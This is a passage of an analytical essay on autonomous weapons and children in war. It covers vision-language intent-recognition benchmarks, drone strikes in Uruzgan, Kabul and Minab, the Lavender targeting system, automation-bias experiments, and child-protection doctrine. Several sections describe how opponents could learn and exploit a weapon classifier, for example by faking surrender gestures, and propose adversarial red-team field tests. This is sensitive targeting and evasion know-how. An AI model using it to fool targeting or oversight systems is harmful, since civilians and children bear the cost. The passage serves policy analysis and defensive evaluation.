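| Fleeing recruit | A figure with a rifle, moving away fast | Whether he has left the fight or is changing position | Attack on the boy | No attack |

When these rules spare a child, it is by luck. A weapon that attacked only people who were both armed and approaching would attack no one in the table. But it would not attack a sniper lying still either, and it would kill the boy if he ran towards the government soldiers to surrender, which he might well do because his commander is behind him.

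Even a correct finding that someone is armed proves little about whether they are a fighter. Scharre often saw armed men in the Afghan mountains who were not Taliban. They carried guns to protect their property from bandits, and his team was not allowed to shoot them.

### How software classifies behaviour

An activity-recognition program usually works from a fixed list of activities. It locates a person's joints in each frame of a video, tracks how they move, scores every activity on the list, and outputs the one with the highest score.

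A program can recognise actions well when its list is short and people are trying to make their meaning clear. In *UAV-GESTURE*, Perera, Law and Chahl (2019) used a drone outdoors to film 13 signals for guiding aircraft and helicopters. Their program classified 91.9 per cent of the gestures correctly, though the dataset had only 119 clips. Ground crews use such signals because they are hard to confuse. Surrender has no agreed signal. A program whose list includes "aiming a weapon" but not "playing" may well classify children with toy guns as "aiming a weapon".

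A vision-language model can answer written questions about a video without a list. It converts the video frames into numbers, which a language model processes together with the question to generate an answer. If someone asked why the girl is walking around the rocks, the answer could take into account the goats, the village and her glances.

*IntentVLM* (Rahimi, Grislain and colleagues, 2026) splits this task into two stages. One model generates possible goals from the video. A second model takes up to five of them, estimates how probable each is given the video and the question, and selects the most probable. For the girl, the candidates might be herding goats, looking for a lost animal or visiting the strangers. The second model cannot select "reporting to fighters" if the first never generates it. Even if the first does, the second may still select herding because herding explains most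 of what the camera recorded.

Rahimi and colleagues also assume that the person in the video is not deceiving anyone. That is reasonable for the household robots they have in mind, but it does not hold for the girl, because the goats were there to deceive the soldiers.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

IntentVLM reached up to 80 per cent accuracy, which its developers describe as matching human performance. One of its two tests was IntentQA. *IntentQA* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest version of this test, which has 16,297 questions about 4,303 videos of everyday life. The researchers chose actions whose meaning depends on the setting. Someone pointing at a cup probably wants water during a meal, but probably wants the cup washed if it is in a full sink. A weapon would also have to infer intent from context in the case of the girl and her goats, so the result is relevant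 even though nobody in the videos is at war.

Other scores can overstate how well a system understands what it sees and hears. On IntentBench, another test of understanding people's intentions, *MODF-SIR* (2026) reports an average of 70.3 per cent for its own system, close to some commercial models. But *Reasoning for Social Audio-Visual Question Answering* (2026) found that language models could answer about 23 per cent of the IntentBench questions correctly from the wording alone, without video or sound. If MODF-SIR's system also got all of those right, it answered only about 61 per cent of the others correctly.

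*A doctrine-grounded visual question answering dataset for Tactical Combat Casualty Care* (2026) reports the test closest to a battlefield, in which five openly available models had to recognise treatments for combat casualties. On the 204 questions that came with several frames, four of the models scored between 7.8 and 12.7 percentage points lower when they received only the first frame. Microsoft's Phi-3.5-Vision, for example, fell from 71.6 to 63.7 per cent. A weapon that classified a person from a single image would lose similar information, such as whether a man on the ground had just fallen or had been crawling towards a gun.

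The researchers also swapped in frames that showed a different treatment. Four models then scored between 4 and 14 per cent, below the 20 per cent expected from random guessing, so they had been relying on the images. Phi-3.5-Vision still scored 33 per cent, which suggests that it drew some of its answers from the text.

No one seems to have published a test of whether a machine recognises surrender in combat. *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023) proposed training software on online war videos to recognise the signs wounded soldiers use to show they are no longer fighting, but described the collection of videos only as something that "could be built up".

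Most of the models in these tests are small or no longer new, and the best commercial systems of late 2026 would probably do better. But even a much higher score could be too low for a weapon. Suppose two of every 1,000 children who come near patrols are lookouts. Software that flagged both of them and 1 per cent of the other children would wrongly flag about ten who were herding goats or walking home.

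### Few examples and disputed labels

To do better, developers would need many reliably labeled videos of children in combat. Military collections are small, although everyday videos are plentiful. *UAVs Meet LLMs* (2025), a survey of drone research, describes one collection of military images with 7,192 for training and 257 for testing. Armies probably hold far more, but only a small part will show a child lookout or a fleeing recruit. Actors can stage such scenes, but software trained on them may learn how actors move rather than how children move in combat.

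What the child was doing is also often unknown. Scharre's team learned what the chirping was because fighters came and the soldiers survived to think about it. If they had shot the girl at once, they might have recorded her as a lookout or as a goatherd, and nobody could have checked. An army that trains software on its own strike videos will often be using guesses like these.

People may disagree about the label even when they know the facts. IntentQA kept an item only if all three people who checked it agreed, which is a sensible way to get clean data about household objects such as cups and sinks. If someone collected videos of children in war by the same rule, the video of the fleeing boy would be dropped because Pack and Provost would disagree about him. The test would then contain mainly easy cases, and a high score would be weak evidence that a machine could judge cases like his. Taking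 a majority vote would keep the video but hide the disagreement.

Engineers could look for patterns in the software's mistakes instead of using one overall score. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses vision-language models to group the images a classifier got wrong and describe what each group has in common. On a civilian image collection, the method found flaws that the team had added on purpose. On military images, it grouped the errors by surroundings, but the descriptions of those groups overlapped. An engineer might learn that the software makes mistakes near trees but not that it mistakes fleeing boys for attackers.

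### When fighters learn what is harmless

Suppose an army programs its weapons to spare anyone who raises both arms and waves a white cloth. Scharre points out that enemy fighters may not know this gesture is required, or may use another one, and that those who do know it can wave the cloth and keep advancing.

The second problem would remain even if the software recognised the gesture perfectly. If 98 of the first 100 people who wave a cloth are surrendering, the gesture is good evidence of surrender, but it becomes poor evidence if fighters then learn the rule and half of those who wave are bluffing. The 2023 proposal on protective signs recommends hardening software against manipulated images, but this would not stop a fighter from bluffing by raising his arms, because the image of him is accurate.

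Petro's worry that restraint encourages armed groups to recruit children applies here too. If weapons classify children with goats as harmless, commanders have a reason to send more children out with goats as lookouts. If the army then retrains its software to classify such children as possible threats, it endangers those who are only herding.

Soldiers also fall for tricks, and after a false surrender they may shoot people who are really surrendering. But a trick that works on one drone will work on every drone with the same software until the army updates it. An update can reach all the drones at once, whereas a warning to soldiers may take weeks to reach every platoon. Which side gains depends on how fast the army notices the trick, and it will be slow to notice if nobody checks whom its drones spared or killed.

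### "Not yet"

One claim critics make about these difficulties concerns only current technology, so new technology could prove it wrong. Georgia Haines, a legal adviser at the Red Cross, told NPR in a report carried by WGCU in November 2026 that autonomous weapons cannot understand contextual signals as a human can, "based on the technology we are seeing".

Resting the case for human control on this claim alone would be rash. In 2018 Scharre wrote that computers fell far short of humans in understanding context. Eight years later, IntentVLM's developers report human-level results on a test designed around context, though in everyday scenes. A weakness can also disappear quickly once someone collects the right data. *STATUS Bench* (2025) tested whether models could tell what state an object was in, and many openly available ones did no better than chance. Further training on 13 million examples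 raised accuracy to about the level of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Software that tells a slung rifle from a shouldered one might improve in the same way.

Refuting the claim that machines cannot yet judge what a child is doing would take a field test in which the organisers know what every person is doing. Actors of different ages would play with toy guns, spy on patrols, flee, surrender and pretend to be wounded, while drones filmed them from realistic distances, through smoke and at night. Trained soldiers would judge the same footage in the same few seconds as the software. An opposing team would then learn how the software behaves and try to exploit it in a repeat of the test. If the software wrongly identified no more children as targets than the soldiers did in both tests, the claim would no longer hold for those conditions. An independent body would have to publish the errors for each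 kind of conduct, because a good average could hide the fact that the software misjudged every boy who fled.

*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that critics hold autonomous weapons to a standard that the rule of distinction does not contain. That is fair for an attack like the one in Schmitt's empty desert, but where children are present, a person or a machine has to distinguish a child acting as a lookout from one herding goats.

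### "Never"

The other claim is that no classifier could do this, however good it became. The ICRC writes that deciding who is a combatant calls for "values-based assessments", which resist being reduced entirely to a formula. Human Rights Watch's 2012 announcement said that fully autonomous weapons "would inherently lack human qualities" that restrain the killing of civilians. A careful version of the argument has four steps:

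1. Whether to attack a child depends partly on facts, such as whether the chirping came from a radio, and partly on value judgements, such as how much doubt is too much or whether the child's age should count.
2. A classifier learns from labels that people chose, so it reproduces their value judgements along with their beliefs about the facts.
3. People who agree on all the facts can still choose different labels.
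4. A high score therefore shows that the classifier agrees with the people who labelled the data, not that their values were right.

The field test would not address this argument, because its organisers would have to decide what counts as a correct answer before they could score anyone. Even if a machine had identified the girl on the mountain as a lookout with complete certainty, whether to shoot her would still have been an open question. A weapon that attacks every lawful target would have shot her, which Scharre's team would not have done.

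Progress in AI weakens a cruder version of the claim, that a machine can only apply the law and so would have killed her. Current language models have learned from a vast amount of writing in which people condemn the killing of small children. If someone described the girl to one of them, it would probably advise against shooting. But its answer would come from what people wrote and how its developers trained it, and an army that wanted a different answer could train it differently.

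People have to decide which values a weapon should follow, and answer for that decision, because the weapon's accuracy cannot show which values are right. One could object that soldiers also learn their values from other people, and nobody concludes that soldiers cannot judge. This refutes the view that no machine could ever reach the verdict of a conscientious soldier, but it does not answer the narrower point about accuracy.

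Before launch, people could set a rule that the weapon must never fire at anyone who looks like a small child, which would have protected the girl with the goats. Deciding in advance about the fifteen-year-old is much harder. The right answer may depend on which way he runs, what he does with the rifle and whether his own commander is shooting at him, and nobody can list every such detail before the weapon takes off.

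## Does a human decision-maker protect children in practice?

A person watching a fifteen-year-old recruit turn and run might judge him correctly, and both campaigners for a ban and supporters of required human control count on that. Governments that oppose a treaty also rely on people, mainly the commanders, analysts and lawyers who apply existing law before an attack. But people also decided on the Colombian air strikes that killed minors. After some other attacks, investigators have established what the people involved knew about the children and what they did about it.

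Such inquiries follow disasters and seldom take place when an operator notices a child and holds fire. The cases therefore help explain how human judgement fails, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often it does.

### The convoy in Uruzgan

On 21 February 2010 the crew of an American Predator drone followed two SUVs and a pickup truck through Uruzgan province in Afghanistan for about three and a half hours. The vehicles were carrying more than 30 civilians. American special forces and Afghan troops were on an operation in the village of Khod, and intercepted messages described insurgents massing to attack them. The special forces commander could not see the vehicles. He relied on the drone crew, who worked from an air base near Las Vegas, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010).

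A second group was watching the same video at Hurlburt Field, an air base in Florida. HuffPost's *Kill Chain* describes a small team there that included two "screeners", the senior of whom was a civilian contractor. The screeners reported seeing children.

The drone crew resisted the report. According to Swanson, the American Civil Liberties Union obtained a transcript of the crew's words in 2011, and the Los Angeles Times published it. One crew member complained that the screeners were quick to call out children but not rifles. The crew did report possible children, whom they took to be about twelve. The soldier coordinating aircraft for the ground unit said that a twelve- or thirteen-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous. That is close to Pack's reading of the law, but the soldier assumed that the child had a weapon.

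There was also pressure to act. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)* reports that at 5.31 in the morning the commander of an AC-130 gunship warned that he was almost out of fuel and could stay only about five more minutes unless he had a target to attack. The gunship did not attack, but helicopters later fired missiles and rockets at the three vehicles. The helicopter crews stopped firing when they saw brightly coloured clothing, which suggested that some of the passengers were women.

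Major General Timothy McHale, who investigated for the American command, found that the drone personnel had "ignored or downplayed" information that the convoy was anything other than an attacking force (U.S. Forces Afghanistan, *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings*, 2010). The command posts that should have checked the crew's reports failed to analyse them properly. McHale credited the ground commander with "tactical patience" for waiting several hours, but this helped little because the commander believed the vehicles held only armed insurgents. The US Air Force (2010) acknowledged discrepancies in communication, experience and decision-making.

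The attack put children in the line of fire after people had seen them, although accounts of who died conflict. Stars and Stripes reported that the American investigation counted 23 dead, all men, and 12 injured, including a woman and three children. The Afghan cabinet counted 27 dead, including four women and a child. The American military later put the number of dead at 15 or 16. A photo caption in The Week's *Anatomy of a tragic error* mentions two children among the dead.

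A pedestrian detector that misses a child gives no warning. The screeners in Uruzgan correctly warned that children were present, but colleagues who expected insurgents argued the warning down. Those colleagues also asked for stronger proof that someone was a child than that someone was a fighter, although the law presumes in cases of doubt that a person is a civilian. The helicopter crews did what Shany and Shereshevsky hope a soldier will do, but only after firing their first shots.

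Commanders can change how carefully people decide. General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the NATO forces, formally reprimanded four officers, admonished two more and ordered new training. Stars and Stripes reported that civilian casualties from air strikes had fallen that year, after he tightened the rules on air power, but a few months of figures are not enough to separate the effect of his rules from everything else in the war.

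### The car in Kabul

On 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members and many more Afghans at Kabul airport, an American drone fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla in the city. Its operators had followed the car for about eight hours and believed the driver was preparing a second bombing for Islamic State. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. The missile killed him and nine other civilians, including seven children, the youngest aged two.

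The military first claimed that further explosions after the strike pointed to explosives in the car. Three weeks later it admitted that it had killed only civilians.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reported in November 2021 that his inquiry had found no violation of the law of war. He blamed poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new information as support for what one already believes. Each stop the driver made seemed to fit the theory of a bomb. The video showed one child in the strike area two minutes before launch. Said considered the child easy to miss in real time and visible mainly to someone looking for children.

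Two minutes is long enough to call off a strike, so it would have been worth having someone look for children. Said recommended adding people to the strike cell to challenge the prevailing view. CNN reported in September 2021 that the CIA had warned of possible children at the site, but only seconds before the missile hit. If that report is right, someone did see them, but the warning had no quick way to reach the person who could stop the attack.

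The operators thought that holding fire might let a bomb reach the crowds at the airport, so caution also seemed to put civilians at risk. They were wrong about the bomb, but the military disciplined nobody. An instruction to hold fire whenever in doubt would have been harder to follow that day than it looks in hindsight.

These two strikes only partly fit Arkin's humanitarian argument for autonomy. The soldier in his argument kills because he fears for his own life, but the drone crews were in no danger. The crews made their mistakes because they held on to an early theory, and a machine without fear would make the same mistake if someone sent it after the wrong car.

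### Twenty seconds for a name

People formed the mistaken theory themselves in the Uruzgan and Kabul strikes, whereas software allegedly supplied it in the case of Lavender, one of the two Israeli systems described earlier. The journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers for an April 2024 report in +972 Magazine and its partner Local Call. They said that Lavender rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad, and that at its peak it had marked about 37,000 as suspected militants.

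One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each marked person before authorising a bombing. He mainly checked that the target was male, which he could do by listening to a voice. The reasoning was that these groups have no women fighters, so a woman's voice meant the software had made a mistake. The officers also said the army approved wide use of the lists after checking a sample of several hundred names by hand and finding about 10 per cent of them wrong.

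The check for a male voice could catch only one kind of error. The same officer said many mistakes occurred because a Hamas member had given his phone to a son, a brother or another man. A teenage boy carrying his father's phone would pass the check.

One source said that Lavender marked some minors as targets, because it didn't require targets to be over 17, although operatives normally were. The article doesn't say how many minors Lavender marked or whether any of them died as a result. Children were also in danger as bystanders. The officers said that the army often bombed suspected militants at home, where their families were, and that in the first weeks of the war it accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for one junior militant.

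The Israel Defense Forces dispute this. They deny that any AI system identifies terrorists for them, and say that analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful and that officers assess the expected civilian harm every time. Six sources who describe the same practice are hard to dismiss, but they are anonymous, and outsiders cannot inspect the system or the records of approvals. The army calls Lavender a database, but a 20-second check would be no more careful if that were true. The two sides disagree most about what analysts did with a name once they had it.

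If the officers' numbers are right, the length of the list explains why the reviews were so short. Checking 37,000 names for 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. At one hour per name, 20 analysts working eight hours a day would need more than seven months. If the 10 per cent error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the people on it did not belong there.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. It was the deadliest reported strike of the war, according to *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (Frankel, 2026). *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports more than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children, and calls the strike the deadliest American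 targeting error for children this century.

Other counts are close. Airwars, a group that monitors civilian casualties, identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children aged 13 or younger, according to Outlook India's *US Strike On Iran School In Minab*. Iranian state media reported 168. In March, Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) quoted an Iranian-American journalist who doubted the figures because they all came from the regime. Airwars's identification of individual victims largely resolves that doubt, although nobody has published a complete and verified list.

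Responsibility for the strike is also fairly clear, although the American government has not formally accepted it. *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150* (Stewart and Ali) reported that, within days, military investigators thought American forces had probably carried it out. Human Rights Watch (2026) called for a war crimes investigation in early March.

The school stood beside a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had probably once been part of it. By 2017, walls and separate entrances divided the two. A satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. An American official also told AP that military records had identified the building as a school years earlier. The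 targeting database still listed it as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and planners put it on the target list for the first day.

Officials who took part in the Pentagon's internal investigation told reporters how the people who should have caught the error missed it. The administration wanted an overwhelming opening attack, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm by about 90 per cent. The team at Central Command, which ran the war, had gone from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the site. Such a review was routine but not mandatory, and nobody knows whether it would have caught the mistake.

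If a specialist needed one hour per target, a team of ten would review 1,000 targets in about 12 or 13 working days. One person would need 125, which illustrates the effect of the cuts. Many targets were presumably far from any civilians and would have needed less time, but a lone reviewer could not have kept up with a list that long.

### What the UN mission found

The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran published its conclusions on 17 September. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission found the school building was the intended point of impact, so the missile had not strayed from the base next door. Two missiles hit the school. *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026), from the activist outlet YAC News, quotes the mission's report as saying that the second struck the upper floor, where children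 had moved after the first. The mission describes the interval as brief, while a caption in the Fox News article puts it at about 40 minutes. The difference matters because in 40 minutes somebody might have looked at what the first missile had hit.

The mission concluded that the United States had relied on intelligence about a senior Iranian commander at the site and had not verified it adequately. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports that the mission called the strike reckless and found reasonable grounds to consider it a war crime. The officials who spoke to the press instead emphasised the building's outdated listing. Both accounts could be true, since a tip about a commander would seem more credible if the database listed the building as military. The White House and the State Department rejected the report, and the White House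 said that only the Iranian regime had committed war crimes.

### Did software contribute?

The school was processed as a target in Maven Smart System, software from the American company Palantir that combines more than 150 kinds of data and helps staff prepare and coordinate attacks. In earlier wars, staff took hours to prepare lists of proposed targets. Before the attack on Iran, they did much of this work in minutes with Maven, according to people involved in the internal review.

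Officials also said that some staff at Central Command relied too much on the AI in Maven, expecting it to flag old or inconsistent information about a target. Nobody has explained why they expected this. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

The evidence that software contributed to the strike is therefore testimony from unnamed officials about an unpublished investigation. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* repeats the claim of over-reliance but credits Bloomberg's reporting, so it isn't independent confirmation. Reuters' summary of the UN mission's findings, in the other Straits Times article, doesn't mention software. None of these accounts claims that Maven misclassified an image of the school as a barracks.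 The false classification was years old, and people had failed to correct it.

If the officials are right, the staff took the absence of a warning to mean that someone or something had checked, rather than accepting a wrong answer from a machine. This is also a form of automation bias, and it is hard to notice because a screen without a warning looks the same whether the software found no problem or never ran a check.

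A person familiar with the work told reporters that Palantir added functions after the strike that recheck the intelligence behind a target for reasons to disqualify it, and that these have already caught some anomalies. Software like this could help children because it checks for mistakes in a list that people tend to trust. But it could also make staff even more confident that someone else has done the checking.

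The Pentagon's own report might settle the matter. Officials said it had been nearly complete for months but that Hegseth's advisers planned to hold it back until after the early November elections. The Pentagon does not seem to have released it since.

### What experiments show about deferring to machines

An inquiry can show that people relied on software, but not whether they would have decided differently without it. Experiments can compare the two.

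The study closest to a strike decision is *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024) by Colin Holbrook, Daniel Holman and colleagues. Participants first saw pictures of drone-strike victims, including children, and were told to take the task seriously. They then saw a rapid series of aerial images, each marked as enemy or civilian. One image reappeared without its mark, and the participant had to classify it and decide whether to fire. A robot then gave a random opinion, and the participant could change the decision. When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their classification in about 58 per cent of cases in the first experiment (135 participants) and about 67 per cent in the second (423 participants). Their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent before they heard the robot to close to chance afterwards.

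These volunteers had a deliberately hard memory task and no training or legal duties, so a targeting officer might be more stubborn. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile with help from a human or an AI adviser. People with the least knowledge of AI were somewhat inclined to distrust it, those with a little knowledge trusted it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. This suggests that a short course on AI might lead some officers to trust it too much.

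Wrong suggestions attributed to AI can mislead even experts who interpret images for a living. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience gave the right rating about 80 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right in about 20 per cent of cases, and even the most experienced were right in only about 46 per cent.

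Training in the use of AI doesn't eliminate the problem either. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors with this training a set of cases with advice from a language model. Those whose advice contained errors in half the cases scored about 14 percentage points lower than those whose advice had no errors. Neither medical study involved children in a war zone, but a radiologist has better images than a drone analyst and can usually take more time.

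Emely Rosbach and colleagues (2025) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in images, with and without a time limit. In 7 per cent of cases, the experts abandoned a correct estimate after wrong advice from software. The time limit did not make this more frequent, but the experts seemed to shift their estimates further towards bad advice when they were hurried. Overall, the software improved their performance. This small study and the three and a half hours in Uruzgan are both reasons to doubt that extra time alone would fix a review.

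An older experiment matches the account of Minab best. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) had 80 students monitor instruments in a simple flight simulator. Some had an automatic aid that usually warned them of important events. Students with the aid noticed 59 per cent of the events it missed, while students without it noticed 97 per cent of the same events. The instruments still displayed everything the students needed, but many of those with the aid had stopped looking at them.

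People also get worse at finding things they rarely see. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searched cluttered images for a target object. They missed 7 per cent of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. If a machine is nearly always right, its mistakes are rare, so a human reviewer will probably miss a larger share of them than if the machine made mistakes often.

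### How much a second look is worth

This example uses invented figures to show why a reviewer's source of information matters. Suppose a machine fails to detect 100 out of 1,000 children who are present, and a person reviews every attack before it goes ahead.

If the reviewer has independent information, such as live video from another angle or a report from someone in the street, he may spot 80 per cent of the children the machine missed. That would leave 20 of the 1,000 children undetected, or 2 per cent.

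Now suppose he sees only the image that the machine has already analysed, and that 70 of the 100 children it missed are invisible to people too, because they are behind a wall or only a few pixels tall. He cannot catch those 70 however hard he looks. He catches 80 per cent of the other 30, which leaves six. In total, 76 children remain undetected, or 7.6 per cent, so his review has reduced the number of missed children by less than a quarter.

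Two common faults make human review less effective. A busy reviewer might examine only one case in four properly and approve the rest. Or he might examine every case but wrongly dismiss 5 per cent of the machine's correct alerts, much as the Predator crew argued down the screeners' correct report. The machine recognises 900 of the 1,000 children, so he would put another 45 in danger.

| What the reviewer does | Children undetected or dismissed, independent information | Children undetected or dismissed, same image |
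|---|---|---|
| Examines every case properly | 2% | 7.6% |
| Examines one case in four | 8% | 9.4% |
| Examines every case, but dismisses 5% of correct alerts | 6.5% | 12.1% |

The last figure is higher than the 10 per cent that the machine misses without review. A human reviewer who has no new information and can overrule a warning can therefore leave children worse off than if there were no reviewer. That danger disappears if the reviewer can stop an attack but cannot cancel the machine's alert. This restriction would lead to more false alarms, which would prevent some lawful attacks.

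The calculation holds only if the reviewer wants to spare children he knows about. If the Colombian military knew there were minors in the camp it bombed in 2019, better information would not have saved them.

### When a reviewer can change the outcome

In Uruzgan and Minab, and in Kabul if CNN's report is right, someone had information that pointed to children, but the people who noticed could neither make the decision nor stop it. A drone that simply searched for trucks would have attacked the Uruzgan convoy without anyone asking whether children were present. These cases therefore don't prove that human review adds little, though a supporter of autonomous weapons could read them that way.

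Authority to refuse therefore matters as much as the ability to spot a child. The screeners in Florida could report a child, but the drone crew controlled what the ground commander heard. If the screeners could have paused the attack until somebody resolved their doubt, the crew's irritation would have mattered much less. Said's proposal for designated challengers in Kabul supports the same conclusion, though a challenger whom the commander can ignore would be no better placed than the screeners. People who use this authority also need protection afterwards, so that an analyst who stops three strikes that turn out to have been lawful can stop a fourth without harming her career.

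The authority to refuse a strike does little to protect children unless the reviewer also has independent information about the target. At Minab, a reviewer with full power to refuse who looked only at the targeting database would have read that the building belonged to the Revolutionary Guard and approved the strike. He would have needed the analyst's note from 2019, the old record that identified the building as a school, or a recent satellite image. The officer who listened for a male voice did have new information, but it did not indicate age or membership of an armed group.

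Reviewers need time to obtain that information, and some attacks allow more than others. A commander can postpone an attack on a fixed building, such as the one in Minab, and lose little by waiting a day, and reviewers need only minutes to find playground markings that have been visible since 2018. A moving car that may contain a bomb leaves less time, so the challenger and the second camera have to be ready before anyone starts following it.

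The number of targets limits how carefully people can review each one. A staff that can spend an hour on each target when it prepares ten attacks a day cannot do so when it prepares a thousand. If an army buys software that multiplies the number of proposed targets but keeps the same number of reviewers, it cuts the time for each target, whatever its policy on human judgement. To avoid this, it can hire more reviewers or attack fewer targets. At Central Command, the target list grew while the team that looked for civilians shrank to one person.

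## Safeguards proposed for attacks where children may be present

A reviewer with enough time, up-to-date information and the power to refuse the attack might have saved the pupils in Minab. But no reviewer can protect a child in a cellar if nobody knows the child is there. That child is safer if the army keeps the weapon away from houses altogether. The risk of mistaking a tall boy for a man requires a third kind of safeguard.

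Most published proposals cover civilians in general, while the instruments written for children deal mainly with recruitment, schools and how soldiers should behave. An army that wanted to protect children from autonomous weapons would have to combine the two.

### Canada's doctrine on child soldiers

In March 2017 the Canadian Armed Forces announced Joint Doctrine Note 2017-01, a doctrine for troops who meet child soldiers, and called it an important precedent (Canadian Armed Forces, 2017). They developed it after talks with Senator Roméo Dallaire, who commanded the UN peacekeepers in Rwanda during the 1994 genocide. Under the doctrine, as quoted in Legion Magazine, troops should "seek to de-escalate confrontations with child soldiers" wherever possible, but must be prepared to use deadly force to defend themselves or others. This position falls between Pack's and Provost's, because a child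 who fights isn't immune from attack but soldiers should look for another way first.

A soldier can de-escalate by taking cover, shouting or letting a child run away. A drone that can only explode has far fewer options, so a force that took the Canadian instruction seriously would avoid using one against people where it expects to meet child soldiers.

A second doctrine note, from 2023, covers the prevention of recruitment. According to the Canadian Armed Forces' *Aide-Memoire* (2024), it applies to every kind of operation. Before deploying, staff should ask whether armed groups in the area use child soldiers, and planners should use the findings, including in targeting. Canadian troops must always monitor and report six grave violations against children, including killing and maiming. The definition of a child soldier includes cooks and porters, so an intelligence officer who followed it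 would count them too. This guidance helps with targeting only indirectly, but an officer who has learned that a third of a group is under 18 can hardly defend a target profile that treats everyone in its camp as an adult fighter.

### The Vancouver Principles and the Safe Schools Declaration

Canada launched the Vancouver Principles, 17 political commitments on preventing the recruitment and use of child soldiers, in November 2017. More than 107 countries have endorsed them, according to the Dallaire Institute's *Vancouver Principles*. Under the principle on prevention, peacekeepers should act on credible information to protect children at risk, where their mandate and rules of engagement allow it, according to the Government of Canada's *Chapter 8*. The commitments concern UN peacekeeping, so they don't regulate how a state fights its own wars.

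The Government of Canada's *Appendix A*, one of the supporting documents, is a template for a force commander's order. It provides for child protection focal points in each sector and unit, and assigns roles to intelligence, operations and planning staff. Any army at war could likewise make a named officer responsible for asking about children before each strike. Appointing an officer is not enough, though. Watchlist's *Implementing the Vancouver Principles*, a study of Ghana, Italy, Pakistan, Senegal and Uruguay, found that results depended on political leadership and sustained training, among other things.

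States that endorse the Safe Schools Declaration of 2015 promise to protect schools from attack and to follow guidelines that discourage troops from using them. The guidelines also ask attackers to consider every feasible alternative before striking a school used by the enemy, and to give a warning if circumstances permit. The declaration is not legally binding, but it seems to change some behaviour, since Watchlist's *Report of the Annual Policy Workshop on Children and Armed Conflict* (2026) mentions new laws, training and regional cooperation in support of it. However, keeping soldiers out of a school does not protect it if the attacker's database still lists the building as a barracks.

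### What the UN and Save the Children asked for

Vanessa Frazier, the UN Special Representative for Children and Armed Conflict, became more specific about autonomous weapons during 2026. Her office's 2025 guidance notes were about education and blocked humanitarian aid. In January, according to the United Nations' *Report of the Special Representative of the Secretary-General*, she urged states to endorse the Safe Schools Declaration, the Vancouver Principles and a political declaration on explosive weapons in populated areas. In March, she told the Human Rights Council that autonomous weapons and AI had increased children's exposure to harm, according to the United Nations' *Presentation of the Report of the Special Representative of the Secretary-General* (2026).

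In June, Frazier went further in *Security Council Open Debate on Children and Armed Conflict*, calling for meaningful human control, transparency and accountability, and asking states to build child protection into military planning. She did not define meaningful human control. She also said that half of the harm to children in war could be avoided if states acted with resolve, but gave no basis for the figure.

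At the same debate, UNICEF head Catherine Russell raised concerns about autonomous systems and AI-supported targeting, according to the United Nations' *‘Children Are Not Expendable’, UN Officials Stress* (2026). She asked states to assess the risks to children before making military investments, and to avoid transferring weapons where there is a clear risk that someone will use them for grave violations. To meet that request, a government selling an autonomous drone would have to ask whether the buyer meant to fly it over towns.

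Save the Children's *Child deaths in conflict surge by a third* (2026) links many of the deaths and injuries in 2025 to drones, remotely operated attacks and AI-supported target selection, though the Secretary-General's report gives no separate figure for AI. The charity asked governments to uphold existing rules and invest in programmes that protect children.

In October the Security Council unanimously adopted resolution 2832 on children and digital technologies. The provisions described in Newsbeast's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) cover recruitment and abuse through social networks, gaming platforms and encrypted messages, not weapons.

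None of these requests sets a standard for autonomous weapons. An engineer or officer who wanted to comply with Frazier's request would still have to decide who looks at a target, how long before the attack they look, and what happens if they are unsure. The Vancouver Principles and the Safe Schools Declaration do not settle these points either, and neither do the two Canadian notes, as the armed forces describe them.

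### General rules applied to children

Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes safeguards for civilians generally. In September the organisation urged the Geneva experts to keep a paragraph of their draft under which only a human could change a weapon's targets or mission, and people could deactivate the weapon. It also asked for the text to require that weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.

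In the table, an "extension" applies a general rule to children in a way that no government or organisation seems to have proposed. The illustrative figures in the extensions are invented.

| Failure | Safeguard | Source of the general rule | Extension |
|---|---|---|---|
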